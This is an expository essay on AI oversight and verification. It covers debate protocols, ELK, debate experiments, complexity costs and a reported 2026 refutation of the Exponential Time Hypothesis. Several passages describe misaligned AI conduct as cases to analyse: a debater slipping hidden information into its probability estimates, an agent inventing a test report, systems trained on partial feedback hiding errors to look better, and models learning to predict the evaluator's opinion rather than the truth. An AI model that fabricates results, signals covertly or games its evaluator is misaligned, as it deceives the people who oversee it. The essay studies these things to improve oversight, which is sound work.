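Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways. A debater can usually choose which of many true things to say, in what order and with what emphasis. Holland and colleagues study this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states a probability for each step. When K is 1, the judge overrules her only if her estimate appears to be off by about 0.17 percentage points or more. She can therefore shift many of her estimates slightly, upward if some unrelated fact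 is true and downward if it is false.

One such shift reveals almost nothing, but Holland and colleagues show that the information Alice conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while she remains about as likely to win. Their partial remedy is to have the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This reduces how much Alice can convey through such shifts, but it gives the verifier more work and leaves her other ways to convey information. Their result is mathematical and concerns a simplified debate. It shows that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debater communicates, but not that a debater could change what real people believe.

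The protocols described so far also assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who sometimes gets a check wrong. The person questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. They prove an upper limit on how often the person accepts a false claim, whatever the model does. The proof requires known limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person makes a mistake.

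More checks make it less likely that a false claim gets through, but more likely that a true claim fails by mistake. Suppose each check exposes a false claim with probability one quarter, as in the example of the 99 papers, and the person gets 2% of checks wrong. Eighteen checks are enough to keep false acceptances below 1%, and a true claim passes all of them about 70% of the time. If the person gets 5% of checks wrong, it takes 21 checks, and a true claim passes all of them only about 34% of the time.

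Random checks aren't always worth using. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks only one of its 500 requirements, the organiser needs about 2,300 random checks for a 99% chance of finding the broken one. Checking all 500 once would take less time.

Small random checks are more useful when the full check is too hard for a person to do reliably. For example, to check whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, a person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones. They then multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes five such checks at most about 3% of the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about mental effort, a person could do five of these checks reliably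 but not the full multiplication.

Those assumptions are still untested. In the paper's simulations, a second language model played the person, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models. The guarantee depends on how often human verifiers make mistakes, which the simulations don't measure.

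## When the overseer lacks information rather than computing power

Someone who checks the product of two large tables of numbers has all three tables, and lacks only the time and concentration to redo the multiplication. The definition of NP also gives the verifier the whole input along with the certificate. But overseers of AI systems often can't observe the facts that determine whether an answer is right.

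Suppose a stronger system recommends a chess move. The overseer sees the same board, and the rules and the position determine whether the move wins, so an overseer with unlimited time could check every continuation. Now suppose an AI agent reports that it tested a drug on 40 samples overnight and that 31 responded, and nobody else observed the test. The agent could have written the same report without running the test, so the overseer can't tell whether the test happened just by thinking about the report, even with unlimited time.

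More computing power or a clever protocol can close the computational gap in checking the chess move, but closing the informational gap in the drug report takes new evidence.

### Situations that look the same

Computing power can't make up for missing evidence, as a short proof shows. Let o(s) stand for everything the overseer observes in situation s, including the system's answer, its supporting argument and its replies to questions. In situation a, the system ran the test as reported, so the right verdict is "accept". In situation b, it made up the results, so the right verdict is "reject". Suppose o(a) = o(b). However much the overseer computes, their verdict can depend only on what they observe, so it is the same in both situations and wrong in one of them.

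Choosing at random doesn't help either. An overseer who accepts with probability p in situation a also accepts with probability p in situation b, so they are wrong with probability 1 − p in a and p in b. These add up to 1, so in at least one situation the overseer is wrong at least half the time. For example, an overseer who accepts 95% of honest reports will also accept 95% of the fabricated reports that look the same.

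Asking the agent questions helps only if it can't give the same answers in b that it would have given in a. In the interactive proof for counting satisfying assignments, the verifier catches a lie because it can eventually evaluate the formula itself. But an overseer who asks for the reading from sample 17 has nothing to compare the reply with.

The proof requires the observations to match exactly. For example, invented measurements may be suspiciously regular, and if a careful analysis could detect this, computing power would matter again. The proof also does not cover average accuracy. If one report in 1,000 is fabricated, an overseer who accepts them all is right 99.9% of the time, but that average is not reassuring if the system fabricates results mainly when the stakes are high.

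### Where the missing information is

The drug report is a case of unobserved actions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training from human feedback when people observe only part of what a system does. It proves that, under certain conditions, this training is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both. For instance, an agent that installs software might hide error messages or print a long list of trivial successes. The paper also shows that trainers who know what the raters can't observe, and allow for it, can sometimes work out what the raters want from their ratings, but in other cases the ratings fit several different answers.

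Private data can leave an overseer short of information or only of computing power. In Leike's example of an encrypted picture of a dog, the overseer doesn't have the key, but with ordinary encryption and unlimited computing power, the overseer could try every key until a recognisable picture appeared. This wouldn't work if the sender had used a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. One key would then turn the encrypted file into a dog and another into a cat, and the overseer couldn't tell which key was the real one.

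Expert knowledge is also a mixed case, because it includes both facts and skill at interpreting them. Davidson and colleagues included winning lottery numbers in their tests of commercial models, which can't work out such numbers by reasoning if they never learned them. Few sources repeat these numbers, and the models couldn't reliably both recall and recognise them for any year from 2002 to 2024.

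*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that distinguish a lack of information from a lack of skill. In 1846 Johann Galle observed Neptune through a telescope, which gave him information that no earlier astronomer had. Others had already calculated the planet's position to within about one degree from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so calculation can sometimes recover a fact that nobody has observed directly. In the second example, a drone sends its operator readings from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The operator receives the same readings as the drone's AI system but lacks the skill to interpret them.

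Some information doesn't exist yet. The new diet in Wei's example consists only of bison and broccoli. Until somebody has spent years testing whether it works, the system that proposed it lacks that information too, so an honest answer from the system wouldn't settle the question.

A developer who wants to predict a model's behavior from its parameters, also called weights, lacks computing power rather than information. The developer can read every parameter, and the parameters and the input together determine how probable each possible output is. With unlimited computing power, the developer could therefore work out the model's response to every prompt up to a given length.

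### Eliciting latent knowledge

When a system has information that its overseer lacks, the obvious step is to ask for it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to answer such questions honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presented the problem.

Their main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. *Core assumptions of ELK* quotes their description of its many sensors and actuators, the devices an AI system can use to act on the building. A model predicts what the cameras will record after any sequence of actions, and a planning program looks for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to be there. Alignment Research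 Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility that someone replaces the diamond with a fake. To predict the video, the model may have to work out that the tampering will happen, even though the video won't show it.

Suppose people train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They watch the video for each training case and reward the answer they think is right. Two very different policies would get full marks:

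- Report what the model has worked out about the diamond.
- Report what a person who watched the video would conclude.

The two policies give the same answers whenever the people are right. If the people miss tampering, the honest policy answers "no" and the other answers "yes". The people also believe the answer is "yes", so they would reward the wrong policy. They can't fix this by adding more cases of the same kind, because their feedback can depend only on what they observe.

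The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem "currently unsolved in the worst case". For every training strategy it had thought of, ARC could describe a case in which the model would give clearly wrong answers to simple questions despite having the right information. ARC added that such cases might never come up in practice.

Friedl and colleagues turned this worry into two theorems. Their example is an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the agent may learn to predict the engineer's opinion instead of the code's correctness, and the two will differ on code whose bugs the engineer can't detect. They call an agent that predicts its evaluator's opinion an evaluation simulator.

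One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator, because it scores higher by reproducing the mistakes than by being honest. The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training procedure does not favor any agent over another that does equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

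The impossibility theorem about perfect evaluators rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and they might happen to favour honest ones. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so people might still get around it by examining the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues further assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, treats that translation as the core difficulty.

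The vault is only partly a case of missing information. *Some hacky ELK ideas* points out that the sensor readings after the tampering can be identical to those from a safe vault, but that the model expected the tampering because of signs in earlier readings that people can't recognise. An overseer who received those earlier readings might learn to recognise the signs too, with enough time or help. If the overseer has only the final video, the proof about identical observations applies in full.

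### Experiments that hide a text from the judge

Researchers who want to test oversight need judges weaker than the systems they judge, and the easiest way to weaken a judge is to withhold information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave a judge a difficult question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but withheld the story. In a debate, two people who could read the story argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one person argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. Debaters and consultants could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.

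Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultancies, so debate's advantage came from which passages the judge saw. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opposing debater could have quoted it.

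This is good evidence that an informed opponent can help a judge who lacks information. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the judge did lack the information needed to choose. But the experiment shows little about judges who lack skill, because the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a limited kind of expertise gap. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, they found no significant difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 was poor at quoting useful evidence.

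Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, with language models as the debaters and consultants. Their judges were either people or models that couldn't read the story but were, in the researchers' words, "otherwise as capable". A coin toss would be right 50% of the time:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
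|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The figure for people with the full story comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on the questions in their own study. Debate gave the model judge much of the accuracy it would have gained from reading the story, and gave people nearly all of it. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a judge would probably like best. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

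These experiments don't contradict the proof about identical observations, because the verified quotations give the judge evidence that debaters can't fabricate. Without that verification, a dishonest debater could invent passages to support the wrong answer. The opponent's role is to find evidence the other side left out.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit remains when nothing is hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. In the other six, which covered subjects like mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged.

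In the tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with a debate than without help, but not better than judges who read the article. In the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none over answering directly. Debate beat consultancy in every task, though Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

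Much of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from giving judges access to evidence. The comparison leaves open whether debate can make up for missing skill, since Kenton and colleagues hadn't trained any model to debate or judge debates, and all the models are now old.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers kept hiding the source text from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that a judge who can't read the source must rely on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on the debaters' reasoning skill. This is a reasonable way to compare debaters, but the judge's accuracy also depends on which evidence the debaters reveal, so it is weak evidence of how well judges do when they have read everything and still can't follow it.

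Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges of that kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples. One model proposed and defended a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the whole problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, and compared each debate with a version that had no critic.

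The critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no significant difference in the other two. In one of the three, the gain fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the pairings that improved. Like Leike's bug-finding assistant, the critic could name an input that made a program fail. The judge had the whole problem from the start, so this kind of help addresses a lack of skill.

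In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Rounds of argument after the first criticism had no measurable effect in any pairing. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successes involved the most capable models, so Elasky and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of overall ability.

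In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also gave the debaters no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

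People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a consultancy didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

People clearly benefited, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of missing skill, because the human judges lacked facts about the topics and had no verified quotations to settle disputes. They had to go by which account sounded more plausible. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually picked the true statement before they read anything, so they had less room to improve. A cleaner test would give the same judges the relevant sources in one condition and withhold them in another, then measure how much debate improves their accuracy in each.

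### Which gaps the remedies close

When the missing information is in a document, verified quotations give the overseer some of it. A tool outside the system's control checks each quotation against the source, so the overseer can be sure the words are there. But the tool can't check whether something elsewhere in the document changes their meaning. Only someone who has read the rest can do that, which is why judges who couldn't see the text did better when the system had an opponent than when it acted as a lone consultant.

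A digital signature shows which device or person issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. If a laboratory instrument signs its readings, an agent can't later change 12 responding samples to 31 without invalidating the signature. But it could still put the wrong samples in the instrument and get valid signatures on misleading readings. Similarly, a vault camera will sign false images if a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of it.

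Records can also be incomplete. In Zhang and colleagues' scheduling example, the guarantee depends on two precautions. The organiser lists all the requirements before questioning the model and compares every citation with the original records. If a speaker can't attend on Tuesday but nobody recorded it, a schedule that puts her on Tuesday still passes every check.

The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the random error of one reading. But if a thief has hung a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, 100 images are no better than one. Measuring in a different way helps more. *Some hacky ELK ideas* discusses keeping some sensors out of the system's training, and suggests that this works best when those sensors record an entirely different kind of data and fooling them takes separate work. A scale under the diamond would be one example, since a thief who has fooled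 the cameras would still have to match the diamond's weight.

A second laboratory could repeat the test in the drug report. This wouldn't show whether the agent had run the test it reported, but an overseer who only wants to know whether the drug works may not care. Repetition can't establish whether a one-time event happened, such as an agent copying a customer file last Tuesday.

None of these methods makes a result arrive sooner. People can measure the bison diet's effect on blood cholesterol after a few weeks, but they need evidence that the short-term change predicts long-term health. They can record the system's prediction now and score it years later. The score would help them decide how far to rely on the system's next prediction, but it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to start the diet today.

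Logs are the most direct remedy for unobserved actions, provided that the agent can't edit them. A log that the agent writes itself is just part of its report. A separate program can record every command the agent gives and every reading it receives, but it will miss anything that happens outside the monitored equipment. The overseer would then have the information needed to tell an honest report from a fabricated one, but the log of a single night's work could run to a million lines, and the overseer might not have time to read it. The problem would then be computational rather than informational, and spot checks and debate can help with it.

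## What checking costs in practice

Reading a million-line log at one line a second takes about 278 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks. Complexity theorists would count this among the easiest checks because they classify problems by how fast the work grows with the input, and here it grows only in proportion to the length of the log. But an overseer has to complete one particular check, and can't finish this one if the agent's work needs approval by tomorrow.

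### Polynomial and exponential costs at real sizes

Suppose one method takes n¹⁰ steps on an input of length n, and another takes 1.01ⁿ. The first is polynomial and the second exponential, so the first is faster once the input is long enough, which here means longer than about 9,200. At n = 1,000, the exponential method takes about 21,000 steps, which a computer finishes instantly. The polynomial method takes 10³⁰ steps, which would last about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

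Constant factors also affect how long checking takes. Theorists write O(n) for any running time that is at most some constant times n, whether the constant is 5 or 5 million. If n is the number of lines in a contract and each step takes a lawyer one second, checking a 1,000-line contract takes under an hour and a half when the constant is 5 and more than 150 years when it is 5 million.

### Why solvers succeed on large formulas

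Every known algorithm for Satisfiability is far too slow in the worst case to handle thousands of variables, yet engineers routinely solve formulas much larger than that. The Polytechnic's *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021) says that people can turn problems such as checking a circuit design or scheduling exams into such formulas, which can have thousands or even millions of clauses.

Solvers save most of the work by drawing conclusions from each guess. Take three clauses:

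(not a or b) and (not b or c) and (not c or d)

If the solver sets a to true, the first clause forces b to be true, which forces c and then d, so one guess settles four variables. This chain of forced assignments is called unit propagation. When a guess leads to a contradiction, modern solvers also add a clause that records the cause, so that they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

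Unit propagation is especially effective on formulas that describe circuits. Most of the variables stand for wires inside the circuit, and their values follow once the solver has fixed the inputs. Random formulas lack this structure. The same solvers can fail on random formulas with only about a thousand variables if there are about 4.26 clauses per variable, which is near the point where random formulas stop being satisfiable.

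How much work a check takes depends on the claim. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is an example. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003 that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length by adding up the distances, but confirming that no route was shorter took fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

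By June 2003 researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units (less than 0.01%) too long. The next eleven months of work removed only this remaining uncertainty. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers of routing software ask for a checkable lower bound along with each route. An overseer could ask for a similar bound in other optimisation work, where proof that an answer is close to the best possible will often be enough.

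### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a precise conjecture about how slow 3-SAT algorithms must be. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, cites a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. Later researchers lowered the base, but under ETH no algorithm can lower it below some fixed number greater than 1. If ETH is true, P and NP are different, but disproving it would leave that question open.

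On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic announced its own refutation within hours. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give OpenAI's main bound. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in the length of the formula, the algorithm takes at most

2 to the power of C × n × (log log n) / √(log n)

steps, where the logarithms are natural and C is a constant that OpenAI doesn't state. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so the running time eventually falls below 1.1ⁿ, 1.001ⁿ and every other exponential of this kind. Researchers call such a running time subexponential.

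The algorithm counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which also settles whether there are any. Dias and Lima illustrate one version of it with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. The method finds that number as follows:

1. Give each clause a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiply the two scores, then add up the products for all eight assignments. This total is the count.
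2. In the second clause only, replace y with (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number that the algorithm can vary. The total is now 5 − 2T. At T = 0 the clause is unchanged, so the value there is the original count.
3. At T = 1 the second clause reads "z or z". The clauses no longer share a variable, so the algorithm can count them separately: three ways to satisfy the first times one way to satisfy the second makes 3.
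4. The total is a straight line in T. From its value at T = 1, which is 3, and its slope, which is −2, the algorithm works back to 5 at T = 0.

Splitting a formula of 100 linked variables into two separate groups of 50 cuts the number of assignments to try from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 2⁵⁰. But the clauses of a hard formula link its variables so thoroughly that no single replacement splits it. The algorithm needs many replacements and several values of T, and it has to keep track of the links that remain. The slopes also take a lot of computation, because they still depend on variables from different groups.

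### How long a formula must be to benefit

The fraction (log log n) / √(log n) shrinks slowly, from about 0.71 for a million variables to 0.63 for a trillion and 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. If C is 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 1.4n, so the bound is worse than the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every assignment. Dias and Lima calculate that the bound falls below 2ⁿ only above about 10³² variables if C is 2, and above about 10¹²⁶ if C is 3. The second figure is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰.

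They also extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees no improvement over trying every assignment unless the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the universe has 266. The algorithm might run faster than the proof guarantees.

Anthropic's algorithm is also far from usable. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, compares it with the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowers the size at which it outperforms them from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, or around 10¹²⁶. He argues that better constants can't solve the problem, because for general formulas no algorithm in a family that includes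 Anthropic's would outperform the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The magazine GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported a far smaller threshold of 10 million variables. An unusually small constant could produce a threshold that low, but neither of these detailed analyses found one.

### The state of the review

Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the Lean check followed a day later. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript, with log log n squared. The weaker bound would still refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

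People also have to confirm that the Lean theorem means what it appears to mean. This is harder than it was for the Riemann Hypothesis, which takes two lines to state. A theorem about running time also needs formal definitions of a computer, how it reads a formula, and what counts as a step. If any of these definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove something weaker or irrelevant.

Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime sceptic of ETH. The three wrote that their participation should not count as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and fund a conference. GeekWeek reports that the reviewers plan open working groups, a readable account of the proof and a virtual conference before the end of 2026. The review was still under way in early December, according to Eurasia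 Review.

Some mathematicians objected to OpenAI choosing the reviewers. The day before the announcement, AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians, had advised companies against doing so, and Williams himself said he would have preferred academics to choose. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports his statement that the three reviewers receive no pay and signed no non-disclosure agreement. That reduces concern about their independence, but doesn't settle who should get early access to such results.

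Other researchers have gone ahead without waiting for a verdict. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, and in late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released another argument against ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Two companies and several academics have reached the same conclusion, which is good evidence that ETH is false, though it would be stronger if all of them had worked independently.

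### What a refutation would change

Many theorists would have to revise their work. They often prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which ETH rules out. GeekWeek cites an estimate from Anthropic that more than 800 papers depend on ETH. NDTV relays a report that Daniel Lokshtanov, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, would have to re-examine about 50 of his own papers.

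Much of this work may survive in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the assumption that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. An algorithm running in time 2^(n^0.9) would refute this assumption, but the claimed algorithms are slower than that on long formulas. Some other problems would also gain subexponential algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of finding a large set of unlinked points in a network, but notes that the claims don't obviously help with several problems where the chosen points must form a connected group.

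A subexponential running time would leave P versus NP open, since it can still grow faster than any polynomial. Root.cz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on 23 November, with formal proofs in Lean. Those results would also leave P versus NP open.

In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with the three reviewers, Impagliazzo says that the current result poses no security threat but that later extensions might require stronger encryption. There is a precedent in RSA, whose users choose keys long enough to make factoring impractical on ordinary computers, even though the best known methods run in subexponential time. Even a proof that P = NP might change little at first. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprinted Axios story, quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha saying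 that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

Whatever the reviewers conclude, checking a satisfying assignment will cost exactly what it does now.

### When delegation pays

Hours and money are a better guide than complexity classes for someone deciding whether to delegate a task. Let g be the cost of generating one answer, c the cost of checking it and a the share of answers that the overseer accepts. If the tries are independent, it takes 1/a of them on average to get an accepted answer. Some accepted answers will be wrong, so let L be the expected loss from this for each accepted answer. If w is the cost of doing the work without the system, delegation pays when

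(g + c) / a + L < w.

Suppose a programming task takes eight hours by hand, checking a proposed solution takes two, generating one takes almost no time, and we ignore losses from errors. If 50% of solutions pass, the programmer spends an average of four hours checking for each one accepted, which halves the work. If 20% pass, the average is ten hours, so writing the code by hand is faster. The break-even rate is 25%.

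A programmer can limit the time lost by checking one answer and, if it fails, writing the code by hand. The average time is then c + (1 − a)w. At an acceptance rate of 20%, this comes to 8.4 hours instead of ten. The break-even rate is still 25%, since a single check must save eight hours of work at least a quarter of the time to make up for the time it takes. But the programmer no longer risks checking wrong answers indefinitely on a task that the system can't do. An average can hide such tasks, as it did in Iyengar's mathematics data.

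The term L can easily outweigh the rest. Suppose that 48 of every 100 solutions are right. A two-hour check accepts all 48 and two wrong ones, while a half-hour check accepts all 48 and twelve wrong ones. The table gives the total cost of an accepted solution, depending on how much time each undetected bug later costs:

| Later cost of an undetected bug | Two-hour check | Half-hour check |
|---|---|---|
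| 5 hours | 4.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50 hours | 6.0 hours | 10.8 hours |

If bugs take little time to fix later, the quick check is the better choice. If each one takes 50 hours, delegating with the quick check takes longer overall than writing the code by hand, even though the programmer spends far less time reviewing. Handwritten code has bugs too, so a fair comparison would count only the extra loss from delegating. When a single wrong acceptance could be catastrophic, L depends almost entirely on the false acceptance rate, and the hours saved hardly matter.

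The formula also requires knowing w in advance, but researchers often don't know it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a case where an AI system disproved a conjecture. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that if the experts who gathered to work through the answer had instead spent that time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. By that estimate, checking took as much expert time as finding the answer would have, so delegation saved none. But she also thinks mathematicians had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true and so had no reason to look for a counterexample. The system's answer gave them a reason to look, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

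### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. According to the blogger Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, a single model attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted.

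At that success rate, it would take people far too long to check every attempt. Reviewers spend about 12 hours on a NeurIPS paper, by Leike's figure. At 12 hours each, 4,000 attempts would take 48,000 hours to check, or about 129 hours for every family of results. The model's own checking must have removed most of the failures, and Zvi says its reasoning shows that much of its effort went into verification.

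Reviewing only the released manuscripts, at 12 hours each, would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A difficult proof often takes far longer to review than a conference paper. GeekWeek reports that a team of three spent ten days making OpenAI's refutation of ETH more readable before the announcement. If each of the 372 families needed the same 30 days of labour, the total would be almost 50 working years. This is only a rough estimate because the families vary greatly in difficulty.

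Lean removes much of this burden, but only for results that somebody has formalised. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. When a result has one, people can concentrate on whether the formal statement is right and what they can learn from the proof. That can still be a lot of work. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem AI had solved doubts that there are enough people to understand large numbers of such proofs when peer review is already strained.

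Whoever benefits from generating a proof often leaves the checking to others. A company can release hundreds of manuscripts with some computing and a little staff time, while the work of reading them falls to mathematicians, many of whom do it unpaid. The release can then look worthwhile to the company even if the total effort and expense outweigh the benefit. Companies can take on more of the work themselves. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents another set of results, the company's staff say they helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. AGMAI suggests that companies also supply formal proofs and explain how they chose the problems.

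Impagliazzo expects AI to take over most of the problem solving and leave people to verify and explain the results, at least until AI improves further. If he is right, the number of careful readers will limit how much AI-produced mathematics people can use.

### The labour behind machine-checked software

Formal verification makes the final check easy by requiring far more work beforehand. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers reported in 2009 that designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years and proving that the code met its specification took about 20. They attributed 11 of the 20 to the proof itself and the rest mostly to tools and libraries that others could reuse. Those 11 person-years come to roughly two and a half hours per line of code.

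The developers expected that a similar project would need only six person-years for the proof, because they had learned how to do it and built the tools. That is still almost three times the work of writing the kernel. It could be worthwhile for code that controls an aircraft, where a single fault can kill people, but few companies would do that much work for a website.

In the break-even formula, writing a proof counts toward g, the cost of generation, because the system that supplies the answer can also supply the proof. A proof checker then keeps c low. AI systems that can write such proofs could therefore make verified software much cheaper. The cost of writing and reviewing the specification would fall much less, since people have to decide what the software should do. Maintenance also adds cost, because a change to the code can invalidate parts of the proof.

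### Proofs that a model ran as claimed

A customer who pays to use a large model can't tell whether the provider ran that model or substituted a cheaper one. The customer could check by running the same model, but would need the provider's parameters and expensive hardware. The provider can instead use cryptographic proofs. It first publishes a short code that commits it to a particular set of parameters. For each answer, it then proves, without revealing the parameters, that a model with those parameters produced the answer from the customer's input.

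The proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. One such system is zkLLM. Its developers reported in 2024 that it could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A modern graphics processor can complete the run in about a second, so proving it could take hundreds of times as long, compared with about 60 times for the much simpler task in Guan and colleagues' rewinding experiment. Newer systems may be considerably faster, but the largest commercial models have many more parameters.

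A provider could reduce the cost by producing proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose it has to commit to every answer before it learns which ones the customer will select. If it used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 90 random proofs would expose the substitution about 99% of the time. Like other spot checks, this would catch large-scale substitution but would probably miss a single substituted answer among a million, even if that answer was important.

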